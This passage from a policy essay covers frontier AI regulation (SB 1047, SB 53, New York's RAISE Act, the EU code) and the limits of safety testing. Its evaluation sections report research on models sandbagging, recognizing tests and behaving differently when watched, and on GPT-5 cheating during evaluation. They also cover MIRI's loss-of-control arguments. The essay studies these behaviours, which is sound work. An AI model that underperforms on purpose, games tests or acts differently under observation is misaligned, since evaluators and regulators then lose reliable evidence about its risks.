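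OpenAI's record best fits the weak-rules form of the critique. In 2023 it asked for a licensing system, which did not exist, and in 2024 it opposed a binding bill that did not require licenses. Its preference for federal rules could partly explain this opposition, since Altman had proposed a federal agency, but if OpenAI still wanted that agency, it would presumably have kept asking for it. In May 2025, Altman told the Senate that America needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and Fortune (2025) described the testimony as very different from his 2023 appearance.

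Meta's opposition can be explained without regulatory capture, because the bill would have made its way of releasing models riskier. Anthropic's position is harder to explain. The company already had a written policy with thresholds and tests, so a law requiring something similar would have cost it less than most developers. This resembles the route to entrenchment that a former congressional staffer described to Wei and colleagues. But the changes Anthropic requested made the bill milder for everyone, and its eventual lukewarm support is evidence against the idea that every large developer wants to avoid binding law.

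The venture investors spoke for startups, most of which the bill would never have affected. Their interest was more plausibly indirect, since their companies build on models that Meta and others give away, and the most successful ones hope to spend $100 million on training someday. The investors had warned that big companies would use safety rules to shut out small ones, as the "bootleggers" in Andreessen's argument do, but most of the big companies also opposed the bill. The investors' worry about open models could still be right.

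The dispute over open weights has since produced other alliances. OpenAI joined Microsoft and Meta in signing a letter in favor of open-weight models, but Anthropic did not sign. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 essay, discusses the letter.

### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 for reasons other than those open-source developers had stressed. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill would have applied strict standards to the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone was using it for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

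Newsom's objection that the bill covered only large models is awkward for the open-source camp. The threshold protected small developers from fixed costs, and extending the law to cheap models would have put those costs on the companies least able to pay them. The objection is also a weak reason for a veto. If some small models are dangerous, that is a reason to add a rule for them, and leaving the large ones uncovered does not help.

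His point about use is closer to what IBM and Howard had wanted. It makes sense for harms that depend on the setting, such as an unreliable program deciding who gets a loan, but much less sense for the harms this bill addresses, because a model that can teach someone to make a biological weapon is dangerous in any setting.

Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and thought a California-only approach might be justified. But he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and pointed to guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was still preparing. Amodei had similarly argued that the science was immature, an argument that Yew and Judge treat as a standard way to put off regulation. Newsom did not sell AI models, but he noted at the start of his message that California was home to 32 of the world's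 50 leading AI companies.

In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors called the veto a setback for responsible AI development worldwide. Wiener tried again the next year with SB 53. This time the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to spare startups, and the bill would only require developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down.

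## Whether safety tests can support the standards, 2024–2026

In 2024, Dario Amodei objected to prescriptive rules because the science of testing AI was immature, which suggests that tests will improve with time. Later that year, Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI's technical governance team argued that part of the problem would remain no matter how much work went into the tests.

The legitimation critique depends heavily on whether safety tests can reliably detect danger. A company that makes an if-then commitment tells the public that it may keep scaling as long as its tests find nothing dangerous. If a clean result is weak evidence of safety, the commitment reassures people without good reason, even when the company keeps its word.

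### What a failed task proves

Karnofsky had accepted that a model's failure at a dangerous task proves much less about its abilities than success would. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper one.

Their best example is from cybersecurity. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. If safeguards were required above a 50% threshold, the model would have needed none after the first test but would have needed them after the second, though nobody had retrained it.

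This is better evidence that one test was bad than that no test can be good, because the second team did find the ability. Barnett and Thiergart base the stronger claim on the lack of any principled way to tell when testers have drawn out a model's full abilities.

How much this matters depends on who would use the ability. To rule out misuse, testers only have to find whatever a criminal or a hostile state could find. They may manage this if they have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training and permission to fine-tune it. They lose those advantages if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. Barnett and Thiergart thought that tests could in principle rule out misuse risk from a model, but that the tests of 2024 very probably missed important dangers.

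A model acting on its own is harder to test because it may be better at using its abilities than its testers are at drawing them out. It may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Extra training can bring out a hidden ability if people have examples to train on, such as known software flaws, but they have no examples of attacks that no human has thought of.

Barnett and Thiergart's earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), lists the assumptions behind a reassuring test result. Testers must have thought of every way the model could cause harm. Their harmless substitute tasks must be ones that any dangerous model would pass. And they must have drawn out the model's full ability. In Karnofsky's weapons example, a developer continues because a model did badly on a set of chemistry and biology questions. That decision relies on the second assumption, because it is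 sound only if no model could fail the questions and still coach an attacker.

Predicting what the next model can do takes more assumptions. Most policies look for warning signs, which are lesser abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. Anthropic's 2023 policy assumed that a model would need six times as much effective computing power to get from the warning sign to the dangerous threshold. If it needed only three times as much, a model that narrowly missed the warning sign could cross the threshold during the fourfold increase before its next tests. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can estimate this distance, and that the warning sign and the danger might arrive together if the same underlying improvement causes both. Paul Christiano had expected clear signs of danger to come first. Barnett and Thiergart show that nobody could justify relying on that expectation, but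 not that it was wrong.

Barnett and Thiergart wanted the law to make developers publish and justify these assumptions. Outside experts would review the justifications, and development would stop if they were inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability". Barnett and Thiergart presented this as a practical step toward transparency, but they also thought that several of the assumptions could not currently be justified. The rule would therefore have immediately halted development of any system that regulators classed as high-risk.

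### Safety benchmarks that measured capability

A standard also needs evidence that safeguards work and that a model behaves well, and companies often cite benchmark scores as that evidence. In *Safetywashing* (July 2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues checked whether safety benchmarks measured anything other than how capable a model was.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary ability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They arranged the scores in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they found the weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most, known as the first principal component, or PC₁. A model's capability score is its row of results multiplied by those weights:

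capability score of model *i* = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model, scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

Next, they adjusted each safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, and calculated its Spearman correlation with the capability score, which measures how similarly the two scores rank the models. At 100% the rankings are identical, so the most capable model is also the safest. At −100% one ranking is the reverse of the other, and near zero they are almost unrelated. They also correlated each safety benchmark with training compute, which they knew or could estimate for 21 of the models. They counted anything below 40% as a low correlation. The capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average.

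| Benchmark | What a high score should show | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
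| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Freedom from American stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat refusals | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

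Around half of the benchmarks, including the usual tests of truthfulness and alignment with human preferences, mostly tracked capability. Most of the tests of bias and jailbreak resistance measured something else.

Small differences in design could reverse the result. In a bias benchmark called BBQ, scores on ambiguous questions had a −37.3% correlation with capability, while scores on questions that supply the missing context had a 76.8% correlation. The benchmark's creators had clearly presented the second set of questions as a comparison for the first, but Google DeepMind reported scores on the second set as a safety measure.

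Two measures of calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right, differed just as sharply. In language models, RMS calibration error had only a 20.1% correlation with accuracy, while the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation. The Brier score adds calibration error to a term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so a more accurate model can get a better score even if its calibration hasn't improved.

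Ren and colleagues warned that a company could train a bigger model, report its higher scores for truthfulness and ethics, and call this progress on safety. The correlations show how easily companies could do this, but not how often they did. The properties still matter, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users whatever the reason. Ren and colleagues recommended that safety researchers leave such problems to scaling and work on those that scaling won't fix. They also pointed out that a low correlation doesn't mean a benchmark is any good.

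The study weakens the "then" half of an if-then commitment more than the "if" half. The "if" half tests for dangerous abilities, so its results are expected to rise with capability. The WMDP results even support Karnofsky's premise, since more capable models knew more that would help someone make a weapon. The "then" half needs evidence that a model is under control. If a company used a benchmark like TruthfulQA or MT-Bench for that, scaling up the model would count as a safeguard, which would be a clear case of safety standards legitimizing scaling.

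Ren and colleagues asked the creators of new safety benchmarks to report how closely scores correlate with capability. In 2025 Ren and several others introduced the MASK benchmark, which was designed to measure honesty separately from accuracy, since TruthfulQA had mixed the two together. Such a benchmark is still reliable only if models behave normally during testing, and by then there was good reason to doubt that they did.

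### Models that recognize tests

In 2024, during a test of whether it could find a sentence in a long text, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus wrote that someone may have put the sentence there as a joke or "to test if I was paying attention". *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes how common this has become. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of the runs that checked for scheming. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. These figures are a minimum, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

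Li and colleagues measured this ability directly by collecting 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asking 12 models which were which. They used up to five questions chosen to suit each model. They scored the answers by AUROC, which is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones.

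The experiment shows what models can do when asked, not whether they notice a test unprompted and act on it. Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper bound if the models answered honestly, which the researchers could not check. They also found a flaw that had affected earlier measurements. Regardless of who was judging, judges saw transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, and the identity of the writing model explained 11.25% of the variation in the ratings.

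Several experiments cited by Li and colleagues provide separate evidence that recognizing a test affects a model's behavior. When researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal signals associated with test awareness, the models' safety-related behavior changed. Test awareness can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, because the model may behave well if it thinks someone is watching, or badly if it thinks nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

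Two of the study's researchers work at Britain's AI Security Institute, which runs such tests for the government, so the criticism comes partly from within the field. The researchers want developers to report how recognizable each test is alongside its results, much as Ren wanted them to report the correlation with capability.

### Running out of hard tasks

A test of dangerous abilities is most reassuring when models fail it. In 2023 ARC Evals concluded from GPT-4's poor performance on the task that it probably could not copy itself in the wild. By 2026 testers had fewer such failures to cite as evidence.

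METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) acknowledged that its updated task set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, described the resulting uncertainty in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026), which reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a policy had set a threshold at 24 hours, the estimate could not have shown whether the model had crossed it. Karnofsky later wrote of a "grey zone" in test results.

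Testers can write harder tasks, but someone has to measure how long people take to do them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong essay, estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work and could easily cost more than a million dollars before anyone tests a model.

METR added much longer tasks in November, and some that call for judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and noted in the full title that measuring these abilities is becoming more difficult. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. METR also asked models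 to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, so for now people still have to invent the tests.

The trend seems more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need. The horizons' doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if the human times were wrong by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning an estimate of 12 hours into about 5 or 28.

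Others think the benchmarks overstate what models can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google about real work. The estimated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If Naam is right, a threshold based on such benchmarks could apply much too early, which would be expensive for the developer but would not endanger the public.

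One of MIRI's doubts about forecasting remains, though a steady trend should make forecasting easier. In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart wrote that forecasters had no track record to justify confidence in their predictions. Cotra predicted in January 2026 that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March she thought this much too low. One doubtful forecast doesn't prove MIRI right. Even with a good forecast of general progress, though, a developer wouldn't know which model will be the first to give real help with a pathogen.

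Evaluators with good access can still be unsure what a result means. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR investigate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that, to avoid helping other developers, Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

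Anthropic's policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. It is met, roughly, when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. The company had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already met it, though she had not worked on the report or seen the redacted parts. On 10 November Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The public could not check either conclusion against the most important evidence.

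### What an imperfect test is worth

Evaluators can accept nearly all of this and still defend testing, because people have to make decisions about AI models even when they are uncertain. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that a test finds the ability 80% of the time when it is there and never raises a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 5% (0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.80) ≈ 0.048). If the test would find the ability only 30% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 15% (0.14 ÷ (0.14 + 0.80) ≈ 0.149).

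The result is informative in both cases. But a company that mistakes the worse test for the better one will underestimate the danger by a factor of three. Much of the argument between MIRI and the evaluators is about this detection rate, which is very hard to measure for abilities that nobody has found.

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used an automated review of the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, known as sandbagging, and also caught it cheating many times. OpenAI's answers to a new checklist made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. These checks do address the worry about sandbagging, but they rely on the model's reasoning accurately reflecting what it is doing and on the developer's answers being accurate. METR expected the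 approach to need considerable work as models rapidly became more capable.

Regulators could also ask for something better than a passing score. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a "Validity Case", in which a company must state exactly what its tests support, rely on them for nothing more, and let others challenge and correct the argument. Completing a documentation checklist would not be enough. The proposal resembles MIRI's list of assumptions but is less strict, because it lets officials act on evidence that still has more than one explanation. How much evidence they need would depend on how bad an error would be and whether anyone could reverse it.

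Barnett and Thiergart also saw value in testing. They wanted outside auditors to have the same access as the developer, and they wanted companies to set their red lines well short of the real danger. They thought a worrying result could rally support for restrictions. In their view, tests can show the latest point at which people must act, but waiting until then may be dangerous.

### From weak tests to a halt

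By 2025 MIRI's governance researchers had moved from discussing the limits of testing to planning a halt to AI development. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compared four futures: an internationally agreed halt, an American government project to build advanced AI first, light regulation much like today's, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. Based on their own judgment, they rated the risk of losing control of AI as low only under the halt.

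This conclusion depends on more than weak tests. Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely could respond to weak tests with better tests, insurance or slower releases. Barnett and Scher add the premise that nobody knows how to control AI far smarter than people, and that losing control is the default result of building it soon. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with anything like current methods and understanding would lead to human extinction. Soares's response to the companies in 2023 rested on a similar view. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a clean test result could hardly ever justify going ahead.

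To find common ground with people who don't share the premise, Barnett and Scher proposed first building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand, and deciding later whether to use it. METR similarly hoped in 2023 that a conditional pause would appeal to people on both sides. But governments would control the Off Switch, so a company under commercial pressure could not rewrite the conditions for using it.

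That November MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ban would start at one hundredth of the compute threshold in California's SB 1047. It would have prohibited the training of DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 operations) and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24).

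To enforce this, the coalition would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Karnofsky had said much the same in 2023 about the prospects for a halt, but MIRI wanted a treaty text ready in case governments changed their minds.

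### What a halt would have to measure

The draft treaty is itself a set of standards, with thresholds, permits and inspectors. It avoids some of the problems with testing because it limits computing power instead of dangerous abilities. Inspectors can count chips, and a model that recognizes a test can't use that to make its training run look smaller.

Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, though, and better algorithms make it rougher every year. If, hypothetically, they tripled the usefulness of each operation every year, a run of 10^24 operations four years from now would achieve as much as a run of about 8 × 10^25 today (3^4 = 81). Scher and colleagues foresaw this and would also restrict research that leads toward superintelligence. Officials would then have to decide which research qualifies and find out who is doing it, partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Writing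 and enforcing that rule could easily be harder than agreeing on a test for help with biological weapons.

Ending the halt would be harder still. Barnett and Scher want it to last until the field has "justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophic risk, which might take decades. Somebody would have to judge the evidence, so MIRI's plan eventually needs the proof of safety that its researchers say current tests can't provide. Under a responsible scaling policy, though, a test that misses something may let a dangerous model through, whereas under a halt, inconclusive evidence prolongs the wait. The longer wait is worthwhile for anyone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% or more, but people who put it far lower would be giving up decades of benefits from better AI. Scher and colleagues also list a risk of authoritarian abuse among a halt's drawbacks.

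The treaty would also protect existing developers from new competitors, because it would keep current AI applications available while banning new training runs on the same scale. A company that already had a model above the limit could presumably go on selling it, but no newcomer could legally train a rival. Even so, the incumbents would benefit little, since they could no longer build the more powerful systems that they and their investors are counting on.

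## Standards become law, 2025–2026

In July 2025, the European Union published a code of practice for its AI Act. On 29 September, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom of California signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December. All three drew on the policies that companies had been writing for themselves since 2023. They show how governments put the standards-first strategy into practice and which companies had to bear the cost.

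### What the rules require

California's legislators wrote in the law's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that the major developers had already made published safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that some developers still reported too little to protect the public. Karnofsky had hoped in the Playbook that lawmakers would copy industry practice in this way.

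SB 53 has two tiers of developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Affiliates' revenue counts toward the total, so a small laboratory that belongs to a big company can't qualify for the lower tier's lighter requirements.

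A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, how it responds when a model reaches one, and how it uses outside evaluators. It must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model, and send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. A smaller frontier developer publishes only basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Both kinds of developer must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

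SB 53 gave open-source developers much of what SB 1047 had denied them. It has no shutdown duty, and its cybersecurity provision covers only "unreleased" model weights, so a company can publish a model without having to control the copies. The law also applies a version of the marginal-risk method. A model's output doesn't count toward catastrophic risk if people could find much the same information somewhere other than in a general-purpose AI model. Excluding other models avoids one weakness of the method, which is that one company's dangerous release could excuse the next.

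New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in summer 2025, but the final law closely follows California's. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the law doesn't apply to companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models. This exclusion covers nearly every AI startup. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* notes that the law also exempts academic research.

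In Europe, the duties come from the AI Act, and the code is a voluntary way to meet them. Developers of the most advanced models must evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, judged that the code's safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. Companies that sign can expect less paperwork than those that prove compliance some other way, but signing doesn't create a legal presumption that they comply (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

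| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Training computation | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 for the safety duties |
| Revenue needed for full duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No revenue test |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
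| Relief for small or open developers | Short report below the revenue threshold | Lighter duties below the revenue threshold; academic exemption | Open-source models exempt from some transparency duties unless they pose systemic risk |

The fines differ much more than the duties. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California and $300 million in Europe. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their sale, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

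### Whether any law requires a pause

Neither American law requires developers to stop at a given level of capability. Brookings describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later regulation "without freezing a technology" that many people consider important.

SB 53 gives some legal force to a company's own promises. A large developer that breaks its published framework can be fined up to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster (2025), so a company that has promised a conditional pause would break the law by ignoring that promise. But it can remove the promise at any time, as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. METR had wanted accountability to include a bar on rushed or opaque changes, but SB 53 addresses only the opaque ones.

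The European code comes closest to a conditional pause. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to continue developing or releasing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Simeon Campos had complained in 2023 that companies never specified in their policies how much risk was too much. Under the code, they must define acceptable risk, but they write the criteria themselves.

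This partly supports the legitimation critique. Both American laws treat scaling as normal and require companies to explain how they manage it. But defenders of the policies can say there might have been no law without them, and nothing in the record of either bill suggests that legislators were considering a pause and settled for transparency.

### How the American bills changed

The drafting history is better evidence about regulatory capture than the final texts. By September 2025, legislators had narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and made risk assessments of internally used models confidential. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower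 protections.

New York's bill changed in the same direction. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the governor's version weakened the duties after pressure from the technology industry. A later amendment cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

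These changes fit the weak-rules form of the capture claim. SB 53's revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million during drafting, which spared more challengers and so fits the strict-rules form poorly. Industry groups that opposed the bill, or opposed it unless amended, included the Chamber of Progress, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce. Anthropic supported it, along with labor and civil society groups.

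The committee's analysis doesn't identify who asked for which change. Some changes may have been meant to win Newsom's approval, since he had already vetoed one bill. But concern for startups doesn't easily explain why the audits were dropped, because the revenue threshold already protected startups.

New York's original bill applied to developers who had spent more than $100 million on computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final law uses a revenue test instead. One drawback is that a company with billions from investors but no product to sell has only the lighter duties, however powerful its model.

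### What compliance costs

No state agency or company appears to have published a measured cost of complying with these laws, so the fixed-cost argument can only be tested roughly. The smallest company that could face full duties in California or New York would have revenue of just over $500 million. A compliance cost of $2 million a year would be 0.4% of that revenue, and the cost would have to reach $25 million a year to be 5%.

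A frontier developer below that level only has to report incidents, publish the short report and avoid misleading statements. It has already paid for a training run of more than 10^26 operations, so these requirements are unlikely to drive it out of business.

The worry about entrenchment is more reasonable in Europe, where the safety duties have no revenue test and start at 10^25 operations rather than 10^26. For illustration, if 10^26 operations cost $100 million, a training run at the European threshold would cost $10 million, and a $2 million compliance program would add 20%. Companies that sign the code have less paperwork, which might reduce the burden, but large companies can sign it too.

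### The accusation against Anthropic

Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging startups, according to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

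Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post had provoked Sacks, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). A week later, Dario Amodei published a longer rebuttal, pointing out that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million. The investor Reid Hoffman also defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

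Amodei's argument about SB 53 was more convincing than Sacks's. Anthropic is in the law's top tier, while almost all the startups Sacks wanted to protect are exempt. According to PPC Land, Anthropic had earlier proposed transparency rules that would have applied only to companies with about $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. A company trying to crush startups would not have proposed exempting them. Sacks's claim about who was responsible is also doubtful, because Senator Wiener was writing such bills before Anthropic gave one its lukewarm support.

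A narrower version of the accusation is more plausible. As with SB 1047, the law required little that Anthropic wasn't already doing. But most of Anthropic's large rivals also had safety frameworks, so any advantage was probably small.

The two camps also spent money on elections. In August 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups with more than $100 million to spend against strict AI regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Both sides therefore had money from large AI interests, though Leading the Future's fund was at least five times the size of Anthropic's donation.

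Despite that spending advantage, the industry's groups did poorly in the November midterm elections and the pro-safety groups did well, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). The article also argues that AI decided few votes outside some local contests, so the results are weak evidence of what either side's spending achieved.

### The 2026 access regime

The toughest American restraint on an AI developer came from the administration that Sacks had served, and it targeted Anthropic. In April 2026 the company announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which set up a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are dangerous enough to count as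 "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

The order was supposed to be voluntary and expressly did not authorize any licensing requirement. Lawfare reports that a ceremony to sign an earlier version, which had a 90-day window, was canceled after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders, who objected mainly that it would slow American companies in the race with China. OpenAI and Anthropic both praised the final order.

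Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government seemed worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. The company had seen this method used to find only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set by statute.

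Outsiders could not judge who was right, because the government published neither the order nor its evidence. In Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive*", lawyers wrote that the order most likely relied on a power to tell a company privately that it needs an export license. The Commerce Department had used that power fairly regularly for chip sales to China, but never so broadly. The Department of War had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, so some people suspected the government was singling the company out.

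Commerce withdrew the controls at the end of June, after what Fortune (2026) describes as two weeks of work with Anthropic to align Fable with American interests. By then OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it got the go-ahead for a broad launch in July. By that point the White House was choosing who got early access to new models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), although a White House official denied that the administration approved releases.

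Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amounted to licensing, whatever the order said. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June. The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Two months later, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that the public still did not know which models the framework covered, who could see it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch.

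This episode doesn't fit either form of the capture claim, because Anthropic did not get the rules it wanted and lost its best products for more than two weeks. It also wasn't what advocates of a standards-first strategy had in mind, since the test was classified and the requirements were secret.

A secret process could still protect some companies from competition. In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics warned that the review could become a gatekeeping system that favors incumbents. A new company would have trouble preparing for a test it can't see, and would have fewer contacts in Washington if something went wrong. Conner feared instead that a president could hold back one company's model and let a competitor release its own. That would favor companies on good terms with the president,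 which might not be the largest ones.

The directive is also relevant to the argument about a pause. The government used existing law to take two leading models off the market in a day, over a flaw that the developer considered minor. It could evidently act quickly against a single company when it wanted to. But the directive restricted access to finished models and did not stop Anthropic or anyone else from training larger ones.

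### Anthropic's draft bill

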